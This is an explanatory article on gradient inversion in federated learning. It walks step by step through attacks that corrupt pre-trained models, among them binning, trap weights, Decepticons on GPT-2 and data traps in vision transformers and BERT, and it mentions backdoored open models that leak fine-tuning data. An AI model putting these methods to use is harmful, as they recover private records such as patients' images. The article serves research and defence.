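# Gradient inversion through corrupted pre-trained models in federated learning

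## What does a client trust when it trains a model that someone else supplied?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many owners without collecting the data in one place. Each owner, or *client*, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A central *server* combines the changes and sends out a new version. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name and the standard method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to train on phones while keeping people's photos and typed messages on the device. The method also suits hospitals, because privacy rules often stop them from pooling patient records.

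Federated learning protects a client's data only if the model changes that the client sends do not reveal the data, and sometimes they do. *Gradient inversion* reconstructs training examples from these changes. It can recover much more if someone has tampered with the model beforehand, and one line of attacks assumes that a dishonest server does this. But many clients now start from a large model that a third party has trained, often a free download, and the third party could have corrupted it before any client saw it. It is an open question whether attacks designed for a dishonest server still work when the tampering happens that early. McMahan and colleagues conceded in 2016 that clients would still need "some trust of the server", and a client that downloads its starting model must also trust the model's maker.

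### One round of federated fine-tuning

Tupper and Gagné (2025), in *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Models for Healthcare*, simulated five hospitals collaborating on a model to spot breast-cancer metastases in microscope images of lymph nodes. They used real images from five hospitals and started with a small vision transformer (a common type of neural network for images) from a public library. The transformer had 9.7 million weights and had already been trained on a large general collection of labelled pictures. Continuing to train such a model on a new task is called *fine-tuning*.

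The hospitals must all begin a round from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues showed why by averaging pairs of small networks for reading handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 examples. The average was a bad model when the two networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. Any shared starting weights will do, but pre-trained ones work best. *Where to Begin?* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared random and pre-trained starts on four benchmarks. The pre-trained starts reached a given accuracy in fewer rounds and led to final models up to 40% more accurate. Although the team worked at Meta, it took several of its starting models from public libraries.

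Everything that a client receives before its first training step makes up the *shared initialisation*: the pre-trained weights, the architecture (the plan of layers and connections), and the starting values of any modules added for the new task. From there a round goes like this:

1. The server sends the current model to each hospital.
2. A hospital runs a *batch*, a small group of its own images, through the model and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are.
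3. The hospital computes the *gradient*: for every trainable weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. After one such step, or many, the hospital sends the server an *update*.
5. The server averages the updates, giving more say to hospitals with more images, and the next round begins.

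In the simplest protocol each client takes one step and the update is the gradient itself. If client k holds nₖ of the n examples and sends gradient gₖ, the server replaces the weights w by

w′ = w − η Σₖ (nₖ/n) gₖ

where η is the step size. In *federated averaging*, the more usual protocol, each client takes several steps, arrives at its own weights wₖ, and sends those or their difference from w. The server then sets w′ = Σₖ (nₖ/n) wₖ. Tupper and Gagné had each simulated hospital go once through all its training images in every round, for 20 rounds. For someone who wants to read the data back, the two protocols differ a good deal, since a gradient depends on a single batch while the change over many steps blends the effects of many batches.

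Federations like this also exist outside simulation. *CoM³eT* (Schäfer, Geissler and colleagues, 2026) connected two German university hospitals and a research institute over the ordinary internet to predict whether prostate cancer would return after surgery. The sites exchanged updates every four training steps, and the resulting model performed about as well as one trained on the pooled data.

An attacker usually recovers a piece of an input. A transformer for text splits a sentence into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square *image patches* and treats each patch as a token. The network turns every token into an *embedding*, a vector of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) attacked transformers with embeddings of 768 numbers and image patches of 32 by 32 pixels.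 Anyone who obtains the embeddings of a hospital's image can reconstruct a recognisable picture from them.

### Which weights change

*Full fine-tuning* can change every weight in the model, and the update covers all of them. The survey *Foundational Models and Federated Learning (2025)* describes a project in which clients fine-tune a whole multilingual model for analysing medical transcripts and upload all of it to the server.

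That is expensive for large models, and many federations instead freeze the *backbone*, the big pre-trained part, and train something small. Schäfer and colleagues froze about 87 million weights and trained a component with about 4 million. Two other methods add new parts to the frozen model. An *adapter* is a small trainable block inserted between the frozen layers. It squeezes each embedding down to a much shorter vector, applies a simple non-linear function, and expands the result back to full length. *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a frozen weight matrix W₀ in place and adds to it the product of two thin trainable matrices, so that the layer uses

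W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k. The inner width r, called the *rank*, is small. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank of 8, full fine-tuning would adjust 589,824 numbers, while LoRA adjusts 12,288, about 2% as many.

The client still runs its data through the frozen backbone, but it sends the server no updates for those weights because they have not changed. Some researchers therefore came to regard adapters and LoRA as a privacy measure as well as a way to train and send fewer parameters. Standard gradient inversion did worse against such updates in early tests, but those tests assumed that nobody had tampered with the model.

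### Passive and malicious servers

McMahan and colleagues already knew that an update can leak information about the training data. In their example, a model's input is a list of the words a person has typed. The gradient is non-zero only for those words, so it reveals exactly which ones they were. They expected the summed gradients of denser networks to be harder to extract data from, and later work on gradient inversion has largely examined how much harder it is.

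A *passive server*, usually called "honest but curious" in the literature, follows the protocol and tries to learn what it can from the updates it receives. It typically starts from a random image, computes the gradient this image would have produced, and adjusts the image until the computed gradient resembles the one the hospital sent. A *malicious server* alters the model it sends out so that the updates reveal more. With suitable weights, part of the gradient becomes a scaled copy of a single input, which the server can recover with simple arithmetic.

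Researchers disagree about how seriously to take malicious servers. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, rank the assumptions behind published attacks from 0 to 5 by how easily a real attacker could satisfy them. They put malicious behaviour at 5 and call it "over-assumed", because clients could easily notice how odd the altered models look. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, reach a similar conclusion and advise clients to validate any model they receive. *TIGER (2026)*, which develops an attack for passive servers, says only that malicious changes may be detectable when clients can audit the model. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026), in *MineGrad*, answer that users often download pre-trained models without any formal verification, and that training on phones tends to run at night, when nobody is watching the loss.

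Both sides have a point. A client could notice a strange layer, but it may not check for one. The sceptics' case is strongest for crude changes made by a server, such as a huge extra layer at the front of the network, and weaker for a model that arrives already corrupted, because the client may have no clean copy to compare it with.

### What the attacker can alter and what the attacker can see

The term "malicious server" therefore covers several attackers with different abilities. It is more useful to describe each attacker by what it can alter and what it can see.

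An attacker who can alter the model has, at minimum, one chance to change the backbone, before training starts. A supplier who publishes a model in a public library has only this chance. A server that runs the training can also change the small trainable modules in every round, because it sends out new values each time. *Gradient Inversion Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Sami, Sen and colleagues, 2025) assumes both powers for its attack on adapters, and *MineGrad* assumes both for LoRA.

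An attacker may also be able to change the architecture, which makes it harder to classify the attack as passive or malicious. Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, study a server that leaves the pre-trained weights alone but requires extra trainable position vectors in the transformer's layers. The gradients of those vectors help the server put the pieces of an image in the right places. Badiya and colleagues call this server honest but curious because it hides nothing and the extra vectors improve the model's accuracy. Under Guo and colleagues' definition, a server that modifies the architecture to worsen leakage is malicious. Under either label, the hospital receives a design that leaks more, and the improved accuracy gives it a good reason to accept that design.

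Weights and architecture usually come with program code, and a client that runs the code trusts that too. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors (2026)* describes an attack other than gradient inversion, in which the attacker hides malicious logic in the code files shipped with a language model. When the victim fine-tunes the model, this logic makes it memorise secrets such as passwords for online services.

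Most attacks in federated learning assume that the attacker sees each client's update separately, which is the most favourable case for the attacker. If the clients use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, the server learns only the sum of their updates. An attacker outside the federation may see no updates, only the finished weights, for instance if the hospitals publish their model. If the hospitals instead keep the weights and offer the model as an online service, the attacker sees only its answers to queries. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs (2025)* shows that answers alone can be enough in some settings. In its attack, the provider of an open language model trains it before release so that, after a user fine-tunes it on private data, a secret instruction makes it output the queries in that data.

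| Attacker | Alters | Sees |
|---|---|---|
| Passive server | Nothing | Each client's update |
| Server in Badiya and colleagues | Architecture | Each client's update |
| Server in Sami and colleagues (adapters) | Backbone once, adapters every round | Each client's update |
| Server in Sami and colleagues (LoRA) | Backbone once, LoRA matrices every round | Each client's update |
| Supplier in Feng and Tramèr | Backbone once | Finished weights, or only answers to queries |

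The attacker's knowledge also matters. A taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge of the learning process. In gradient inversion, the most useful knowledge is often a rough idea of what the clients' data look like. An attacker who knows that the hospitals hold lymph-node slides can look for public slides of the same kind and tune an attack on them. Public data used in place of the clients' data are called *auxiliary data*.

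### The supplier and the server may be different parties

In the table, all the attackers who see updates are servers, and the one who sees none is a supplier. Sami and colleagues assume in both their papers that one organisation pre-trains the model and then runs the federation. That arrangement is realistic, and it is the worst one for clients if the organisation is dishonest. But the five hospitals could equally take their model from a public library and ask a university to run the server. When Feng and Tramèr wrote, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted nearly 500,000 models from companies, researchers and other users. An honest university could unknowingly pick a corrupted one and pass it on to every hospital.

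Vetting the server does not protect a client from a corrupted model that someone else supplied. The supplier is in a weaker position than a malicious server, because it can tamper with the model only once and cannot observe the training afterwards. But if the supplier colluded with the server or broke into it, the attacker could combine the corrupted backbone with the server's view of the updates.

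### What "transfer" means

Here, an attack *transfers* if it was designed for a server that alters the model during training but still works when the model was corrupted before training started. Transfer can be partial. For example, an attack may need both a corrupted backbone and new malicious adapters in each round. A supplier could corrupt the backbone before clients download it, but could not carry out the attack as designed without control of the server.

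Several conditions make transfer difficult, though not every attacker faces all of them:

- The attacker may have no view of the gradients. A malicious server can read an input out of an update as soon as it arrives, so its trick has to work for only one step. A supplier who sees only the finished model needs the captured input to stay legible in the weights through thousands of further steps, each of which could overwrite it.
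- The backbone may be frozen. Frozen weights cannot store anything about the training data, and the client sends no gradients for them. Feng and Tramèr designed their main attacks for full fine-tuning and left LoRA to later work.
- Few parameters may be trainable. In the adapter attack, the gradients of one neuron (a single unit in a layer) yield at most one image patch. Sami and colleagues compare the 3,072 neurons in one layer of a standard vision transformer, all of them available under full fine-tuning, with the 64 or fewer in a typical adapter. LoRA is similarly tight: each of its matrices yields only as many gradient vectors as its rank, typically between 1 and 64.
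- The client may check the model or protect its updates. It can inspect the weights before training, take more local steps before it sends anything, use secure aggregation, or add noise through DP-SGD, a training method with a provable limit on leakage. The corrupted model also has to be good at its job. If fine-tuning goes badly, the hospitals will probably try other settings or download a different model.

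## How can a gradient contain a readable copy of the training data?

The simplest way to turn an update back into a training example relies on a common component of neural networks, the fully connected layer. Each neuron in such a layer takes in a list of numbers x, for instance the brightness of every pixel in an image, and computes

h = ReLU(w·x + b)

A neuron multiplies each number in its input x by a weight from w, adds up the products, and adds one more trainable number b, the *bias*. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron *activates* on an input when w·x + b is positive.

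Suppose a client trains on a single input and the neuron activates. Let δ be the rate at which the loss changes as w·x + b rises. A small increase in the bias raises the sum by the same amount, so the gradient for b is δ. A small increase in one of the weights raises the sum by that amount times the matching number in x, so the gradient for w is δ times x:

∂L/∂b = δ

∂L/∂w = δx

The client sends the gradients for both w and b, and dividing the first by the second gives x exactly. This works whatever the rest of the network looks like, as long as δ is not zero, and the server does not need to know δ. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) compares this with the perceptron, an early learning algorithm that added an input to the weights whenever it misclassified that input. Training on an example still adds a multiple of it to the weights.

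### From one input to a batch

Clients usually train on a batch, and the gradient is then an average over all the inputs in it. Dividing one part by the other now gives

(∂L/∂w) / (∂L/∂b) = Σⱼ αⱼxⱼ, where αⱼ = δⱼ / Σₖ δₖ

and δⱼ is the loss derivative for input j. The server gets a weighted sum of the inputs. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, point out that the weights αⱼ always add up to 1. Some of them can be negative, so the sum need not resemble any of the inputs, or even their average.

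An input that does not activate the neuron has a δⱼ of zero and drops out of the sum. If only one input in the batch activates a neuron, the ratio at that neuron is an exact copy of that input. This happens even in networks with random, untampered weights. Boenisch and colleagues tested such networks with 1,000 neurons in the first layer and found that a passive server could read out about 22% of a batch of 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and about 25% of a batch of 100 film reviews. A malicious server tries to make it typical for only one input to activate a neuron.

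### Binning

The attack in *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) gives every neuron in a layer the same weights, so they all measure the same quantity, or *projection*, of the input, such as the average brightness of an image. The neurons differ only in their biases, which act as thresholds and rise in steps from one neuron to the next. An input whose brightness falls between two neighbouring thresholds activates one of the two neurons but not the other. If no other input falls in that gap, the two neurons' gradients differ only by that input's contribution.

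A small case shows the arithmetic. A client's batch holds two inputs, (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.7, 0.9). The projection is the mean, which is 0.4 for one and 0.7 for the other. Neuron 1 has a threshold of 0.3 and activates on both inputs. Neuron 2 has a threshold of 0.6 and activates only on (0.5, 0.7, 0.9). Let the loss derivatives be 0.5 for (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) and −0.2 for (0.5, 0.7, 0.9). The weight gradient at neuron 1 is then

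0.5 × (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) − 0.2 × (0.5, 0.7, 0.9) = (0, 0.06, 0.12)

and its bias gradient is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. (The client would also divide everything by two, the batch size, but this cancels in the ratios.)

| | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (0, 0.06, 0.12) | 0.3 | (0, 0.2, 0.4) |
| Neuron 2 | (−0.10, −0.14, −0.18) | −0.2 | (0.5, 0.7, 0.9) |
| Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 | (0.10, 0.20, 0.30) | 0.5 | (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) |

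The ratio at neuron 1 is a blend of the two inputs and matches neither. Neuron 2 gives one input exactly, and the subtraction gives the other exactly.

The subtraction works only if each input has the same loss derivative at both neurons. If the derivative for (0.5, 0.7, 0.9) were −0.2 at neuron 1 but −0.3 at neuron 2, some of that input would remain after the subtraction, and the server would get (0.25, 0.45, 0.65) instead of (0.2, 0.4, 0.6). Fowl and colleagues prevent this by also controlling the next step in the network so that it treats all the neurons alike, for example by averaging their outputs.

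At full scale, each gap, or *bin*, should be equally likely to catch an input, so the server needs a rough estimate of how the projection varies across data like the client's. For brightness, 0.1% of ImageNet was enough auxiliary data for a close estimate. Fowl and colleagues put a layer with 128 bins in front of a standard image network and computed a gradient over 64 ImageNet photographs. If 64 images fall at random into 128 equally likely bins, each has about a 61% chance of being alone. In the experiment, about 66% of the images were recovered in identifiable form, most of them almost perfectly. In another test, the team kept one narrow bin and recovered a single photograph, accurate to machine precision, from a gradient averaged over 16,384 images.

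The extra layer changes the architecture, although a model that already has a wide fully connected layer needs only new weights. A server can keep the layer looking normal for most of training and send the stepped thresholds in whichever round it chooses. But a supplier would have to ship the thresholds from the start. Each training step then shifts them a little, so the earliest updates would be the easiest to read.

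### Trap weights

Boenisch and colleagues objected that a layer in which every neuron has the same weights is easy to spot. Their alternative, *trap weights*, gives each neuron its own random weights, half of them negative and half positive, with the positive ones slightly too small to balance the negative ones. When the input values lie between 0 and 1, the sum usually comes out below zero and the neuron stays inactive. Because the weights are random, different neurons activate on different inputs, and many activate on just one. (Data traps, which store an input in the model's weights for later, are a separate invention.)

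With trap weights, the share of active neurons that responded to exactly one ImageNet photograph rose from 4.4% to 51.4%. The server recovered exact copies of 45.7% of the photographs in a batch of 100, compared with 21.8% with random weights. Increasing the layer from 1,000 to 3,000 neurons raised recovery with trap weights to 57.9%. For film reviews, the server recovered 65.4%. Recovery fell as batches grew, and with 1,000 neurons the server recovered 28.8% of a batch of 200 photographs.

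Recovery is very sensitive to the ratio between positive and negative weights. On ImageNet, changing the ratio by about half a percent cut recovery from 45.7% to 5.5%. The attacker therefore needs data to tune the ratio, but it does not have to be the clients' own. A ratio tuned on ImageNet worked as well on Open Images, another photograph collection, as one tuned on Open Images.

Binning and trap weights are set by hand, but in later attacks, such as SEER, the server learns its manipulation by training on auxiliary data.

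### Decepticons: the extension to transformers

A transformer's fully connected layers process each token separately, so even one sentence behaves like a batch, and a long text like a very large one. *Decepticons* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) adapts binning to this case. It assumes that the client checks the architecture, so the server can alter only the weights.

Part of the leak requires no tampering. Melis and colleagues showed in 2019 that the gradient for a model's token embeddings reveals which words a client used. *Decepticons* adds that the size of the gradients shows how often the client used each one, with over 99% accuracy for some models. The server then has all the words but not their order.

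To recover the order, the server places bins in the fully connected layers of every transformer block and spreads the thresholds across them. A block normally transforms the embeddings before passing them on, which would distort what the later bins capture. The attack therefore shrinks each block's contribution to almost nothing and confines it to a single entry of the embedding, so the embeddings reach the later bins nearly intact. An embedding recovered from a bin is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. The server has all the possible position vectors, so it finds the one that fits best, subtracts it, and matches the remainder against the list of words.

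If the update covers many sentences, the server also has to work out which tokens belong together. Attention is the only part of a transformer in which tokens from the same sequence interact, so the attack uses it to tag them. The altered weights make every token attend to the first token of its own sequence and copy part of that token's embedding into its own. All the tokens in a sentence then carry the same tag, which the server uses to group them. Two sentences that start with the same word would get the same tag, although the attacker can choose a different position to copy from.

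The team tested the attack on Wikipedia text. On GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the attack put over 90% of the tokens from a single sequence of more than 1,000 tokens in the correct position. When updates from more than 100 users were combined, with sequences of 32 tokens, it recovered almost all the tokens and put more than half of them in the correct position. Earlier attacks on text had worked only on single sequences of fewer than 25 tokens.

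A server can send such a model for one round and return to normal weights in the next. The model would be much less convincing as a download, because a transformer whose blocks contribute almost nothing would presumably be a poor language model, and a client would have little reason to keep it. An attacker who wants to plant the same mechanism before training therefore has to leave enough of the model working.

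### Searching for the thresholds

For several years, tables with few columns looked safer than images. A neuron divides the space of possible inputs with a flat boundary, so trap weights can isolate an input only if a flat boundary can separate it from the rest of the batch. No such boundary exists for an input surrounded by others, such as the record of a patient whose test results are all near the middle of the batch. *Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for several kinds of random data with a fixed number of columns, the share of records that an attack of this type can isolate shrinks towards zero as the batch grows.

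Binning avoids the limit because an input only has to be alone in the slice between two parallel boundaries. The server needs to know where to put the thresholds, so Diana and colleagues had it search for them. The server first spreads the thresholds between the lowest and highest values the data could take. After each round, it discards the empty slices and divides the others more finely. With 1,000 neurons and 50 rounds, it recovered practically all of 4,096 records of smartphone motion data. Trap weights recovered about 2% in the same number of rounds.

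This search could detect whether a slice was empty, but not whether it held one record or two. It kept dividing the slices until they reached a width the attacker had fixed in advance. If two records were closer together than that, the search returned a blend of them. The attacker would notice a blend of two photographs, but a blend of two rows of numbers looks as plausible as a real row.

*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with a test that certifies when a record is alone in a slice. The server needs no auxiliary data beyond the range of each column. It sets the later layers so that it knows exactly how strongly each neuron influences the output, and corrects the gradients for any differences. As in binning, it then subtracts the gradients of neighbouring neurons to get a *slice vector*, which is the sum of the records in that slice, each multiplied by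 its loss derivative. In the next round, the server divides the slice again and draws new random weights for the last layer, which changes the loss derivatives. It then checks whether the old slice vector is a weighted sum of the new ones.

The two inputs from the earlier example show why this works. Suppose both lie in one slice, so that the slice vector is (0, 0.06, 0.12), and the loss derivatives change to 0.4 and 0.1 in the next round. If a new threshold has separated the inputs, the new slice vectors are (0.08, 0.16, 0.24) and (0.05, 0.07, 0.09). The old vector equals 1.25 times the first minus 2 times the second, so the test succeeds. If the inputs still share a slice, the only new vector is (0.13, 0.23, 0.33), and no multiple of it gives (0, 0.06, 0.12), so the server has to keep dividing. Diana and colleagues proved that the test gives a wrong answer with probability zero under mild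 conditions, mainly that no record in the slice is a weighted sum of the others.

Once a record is alone in its slice, the server recovers it by dividing the slice vector by the matching difference in bias gradients. It can then find the value the model was supposed to predict by working out which value would have produced the observed derivative.

The main experiment used 2,048 Californian census records, with income as the value to predict. The attack recovered all of them in 11 rounds and had verified them by round 12. The 2025 search took 20 rounds, even when the experimenters gave it the ideal slice width. It was faster at the start, with nearly 1,000 correct records after four rounds, but it also returned about 430 false ones and could not distinguish them from the correct ones. On house-price data, the 2025 search found at most 1,000 of the records when its width was badly chosen,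 while the new attack found them all. On the motion data, rounding errors prevented both methods from recovering every record.

These results assume a fully connected network and a client that computes one gradient over its whole dataset in every round. When clients took several local steps instead, the attack recovered between 25% and 84% of 1,024 records and returned some false ones. The attacker also has to send new thresholds in each round and see the client's response. Only a server can do that, so the attack as designed does not work for a supplier who corrupts the model once.

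*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes a method that needs only one round. Once the server has recovered an isolated input and its label, it can calculate what that input contributed to the gradient at every neuron and subtract it. If two inputs activated a neuron, its gradient now contains only the other input, which the server can read out and subtract in turn. As the server subtracts the outer records in the batch, it can recover those in the middle. With altered thresholds and no auxiliary data, the method recovered 98% of a batch of 300. On an honestly trained network, it still recovered 94% to 100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images.

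A supplier could more plausibly plant thresholds for this attack, because they can be set before training starts, but someone still has to see a client's update. The method also requires the network to begin with a fully connected layer followed by ReLU. Vision transformers do not, so the results do not directly apply to a model like the one the five hospitals used.

### Recovery by optimisation

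All these methods are *closed-form*: the server calculates the input directly from the gradient. Passive servers have more often used optimisation, adjusting a dummy input x′ to reduce

‖g(x′) − g‖²

where g(x′) is the dummy's gradient and g is the one that the client sent. The server usually has to guess the label as well. Later versions compare the directions of the two gradients instead of their distance, and add a penalty for images that are less smooth than natural photographs. Some use a generative model to keep the dummy realistic.

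This approach needs neither tampering nor a particular kind of layer, but its results are much less reliable. Different batches can produce nearly identical gradients, and the search can settle on an input the client never had. A strong image model may fill the gaps with convincing but wrong details. It is also slow. Boenisch and colleagues needed about an hour on a high-end graphics processor, with 32 restarts, to reconstruct one small image by optimisation, whereas reading an image out through trap weights took milliseconds.

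The two approaches have begun to merge. Bouros and Liavas note that the ratios at a layer's neurons are all weighted sums of the same few inputs. A passive server with enough of these ratios can therefore work out a small space that must contain the true inputs, and search only there. For eight colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, this cuts the number of unknowns from 24,576 to 56. Reconstructions improved substantially in some settings, and the server did not need to know the exact batch size.

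Optimisation attacks can miss a planted weakness. In *Robbing the Fed*, Fowl and colleagues ran a standard optimisation attack on the same batch of 64 photographs. On the honest model, it identified 6.25% of them. On the tampered model, it failed to find the leak, even though simple subtraction recovers most of the batch from that model. A client that tests a downloaded model with the usual optimisation attacks could therefore wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

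## Does the attack survive if the attacker only supplies the model and never sees an update?

Binning and trap weights rely on someone reading the client's update right after the client computes it. A supplier who only publishes a model never sees an update. Feng and Tramèr were the first to adapt the federated attack to this position. In their main setting, the supplier alters a model once, and a victim downloads it and fine-tunes it on private data. The supplier later obtains the fine-tuned weights, perhaps because the victim has published them, and can extract individual training examples from them. So far this has worked only on small classification tasks, and several choices in the experiments favoured the supplier.

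### Why later training normally destroys a captured input

Suppose x̂ is the only input in a batch that activates a neuron. If η is the step size and δ is the loss derivative, averaged over the batch, one training step changes the neuron's weights and bias to

w′ = w − ηδx̂

b′ = b − ηδ

The supplier chose the initial w and b, so it can subtract them from the trained values. Dividing the change in w by the change in b gives x̂, because η and δ cancel.

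But the victim keeps training, so a planted neuron can mix several images together. In Feng and Tramèr's first experiment, the victim trained on 10,000 images for 20 epochs, or about 3,100 steps, and roughly ten of the images could activate each planted neuron. If all ten activated a neuron in every epoch, its weights would accumulate some 200 contributions, and the supplier would find only their weighted sum.

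### A neuron that closes after one use

Feng and Tramèr solve this with a *data trap*. The update that stores an input in a neuron's weights also pushes the neuron below its activation threshold, so later inputs cannot activate it. Its gradient is then zero, so its weights stay unchanged until training ends. Feng and Tramèr compare this to a latch, the circuit that holds a bit in computer memory.

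After the update, the neuron's sum for any new input x is

w′·x + b′ = (w·x + b) − ηδ(x̂·x + 1)

The trap is closed if this is zero or less for every input the model will see. Two conditions guarantee that:

- x̂·x + 1 is positive for every x. The supplier can arrange this by scaling the neuron's inputs to lie between 0 and 1.
- δ is positive, and large enough for the subtracted term to outweigh w·x + b.

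A trap might have weights (1, 1, 1) and a bias of −2. The input (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) gives 1.2 − 2 = −0.8, which does not activate the trap. The input (0.5, 0.7, 0.9) gives 2.1 − 2 = 0.1, which activates it. If ηδ is 2, the weights become (0, −0.4, −0.8) and the bias becomes −4. No input with values between 0 and 1 can now bring the sum above −4, so the trap is closed. When the supplier gets the finished model, it finds that the weights have changed by (−1, −1.4, −1.8) and the bias by −2. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change gives (0.5, 0.7, 0.9), the captured input.

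If ηδ were −2 instead, the weights would become (2, 2.4, 2.8) and the bias 0. Almost any input would then activate the neuron, so later training would leave a mixture of inputs in its weights.

### Why most traps close

The sign of δ depends on the label of the captured example, which the supplier does not control. Feng and Tramèr assume that the victim is training a classifier and adds a new final layer with random weights and one output for each class. The supplier connects the trap to this layer through a very large weight. When the trap activates, its signal outweighs all the others, and the model gives nearly all the probability to whichever class the random weights score highest.

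Let m be the large weight, vᵢ the random weight from the trap to class i, and sᵢ the probability that the model gives to class i. Let yᵢ be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Then

δ = m · Σᵢ (sᵢ − yᵢ)vᵢ

The favoured class j is the one with the largest vᵢ, and sⱼ is close to 1. If j is the wrong class and t is the true one, the sum is about vⱼ − vₜ, which is positive. Multiplying by m makes it large, and the trap closes. Training weakens whatever led the model to a wrong answer, which here is the trap's own signal. If j is the right class, the sum is slightly negative and the trap opens further.

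A trap closes when the randomly favoured class is wrong. With C classes, this happens with a probability of about 1 − 1/C, which is 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. One sentence in the paper mistakenly gives 1 − 1/C as the failure rate.

A task with two classes is much harder for the supplier to attack, because half the traps would jam. The five hospitals from the earlier example have such a task, since a slide either shows a metastasis or does not. The supplier could do better by publishing a complete medical image classifier, including the final layer, for the hospitals to fine-tune. It could then connect each trap to a class that the captured images probably don't belong to. When Feng and Tramèr controlled the final layer in a test with ten classes, no trap became unrecoverable.

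### How sensitive a trap should be

The bias determines what share p of the training inputs can activate a trap. If p is too small, the trap might never activate. If p is too large, several inputs in one batch may activate the trap together, and it then stores a mixture of them. For D training examples and batches of size B, Feng and Tramèr's rule is that p should be above 1/D and far below 1/B.

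Suppose a hospital has 3,000 images and trains in batches of 32. If the probability p that an image activates a given trap is 0.001, three of the hospital's images will activate that trap on average. The chance that none of them does is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Once one image in a batch has activated the trap, the chance that at least one of the other 31 also activates it is 1 − 0.999³¹, or about 3%.

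| Share p of inputs that activate a trap | Traps that never activate | Activated traps that catch a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 74% | 0.3% |
| 0.001 | 5% | 3% |
| 0.01 | Almost none | 27% |

The supplier therefore needs only a rough idea of what the victim's data look like, though the experiments did not test this directly. Feng and Tramèr set the thresholds using the actual fine-tuning data, and loosened them to imitate an estimate from similar public data.

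A supplier can also target particular kinds of images. A trap responds most strongly to inputs that resemble its weights, so Feng and Tramèr used real photographs as the weights of some traps. The images these traps captured looked much like those photographs and often had nearly the same background. In principle, a supplier interested in one kind of slide could use a public example of it as a trap's weights.

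### Fitting traps into a transformer

In a plain fully connected network, a trap needs little more than one neuron and a large weight. Traps are harder to build in transformers. Their fully connected layers process each token separately, so a simple trap would store only one word or image patch, and the trap next to it would probably store part of a different input. The trap's signal must also pass through many more layers to reach the classifier without damaging the features that make the model useful.

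Feng and Tramèr divide each embedding into three parts. In the vision transformer, 448 of the 768 numbers carry the useful features, 256 hold the data to capture and the information used to select it, and 64 carry signals from the traps to the final layer.

Capturing a whole input requires a family of traps, one for each position, so an image of 49 patches needs 49 traps. Every token carries a position code and a tag shared by all the tokens of the same input. An attention layer computes the tag by averaging the tokens, much as *Decepticons* uses attention to mark which words belong to the same sentence. A trap activates only for a token that is in its position and has a tag similar to the one its family is set to catch. The family shares a single output signal, so all its traps close at the same time.

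Two standard components, *layer normalisation* and GELU, interfere with the trap. Layer normalisation rescales every embedding to a fixed average and spread, which ties the trap's signal to the useful features and can shrink the gradient that has to close the trap. Feng and Tramèr add a large constant to one part of the embedding, which makes the rescaling almost identical for every input. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that never switches off completely, so traces of later inputs leak into a closed trap. Feng and Tramèr reduce the leak by using large signals, for which GELU behaves almost like ReLU, and by damping weak ones. Replacing GELU with ReLU would be simpler, but a client might notice the change in architecture.

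The traps take up space in the model, so Feng and Tramèr cut down existing models to make room for them rather than training new ones. Their vision transformer kept the useful features of only 8 of its 12 blocks, and they had to retrain the reduced model on ImageNet before adding the traps.

### What the traps caught

The first test used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and a small fully connected network with 64 traps. Most of the recovered images were nearly indistinguishable from the originals. Some traps had failed to close and held nothing recognisable, and others held a blend of two photographs.

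The second used ViT-B/32, a standard vision transformer, fine-tuned on about 6,100 photographs from the 101 object categories of Caltech 101. The supplier recovered whole images, though in grey and at low resolution, because each 32×32-pixel patch had to shrink to 8×8 to fit into its embedding. The patches also differ slightly in brightness, but the objects are easy to recognise.

The corrupted transformer reached a test accuracy of 83%, compared with 95.0% for the original model and 91.3% for the reduced model without traps on the same task, so most of the loss came from the traps. Feng and Tramèr suggest that a supplier could recover the lost accuracy by corrupting a larger model, but they did not try this. A hospital might conclude that the task was hard unless it also tested a standard model of the same size, which would show a gap of 12 percentage points.

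The third test used BERT, a widely used language model from Google, on TREC-50, a set of short questions sorted into 50 types. Accuracy was 78%. The supplier recovered 16 sentences, and most of them read as complete questions. One, "what must a las vegas blackjack dealer do when he reaches 16?", matches the original word for word. Several end in stray words, as in "why do heavier objects travel downhill faster? go to college?". A short question leaves the traps for later positions open, which then pick up the end of another question.

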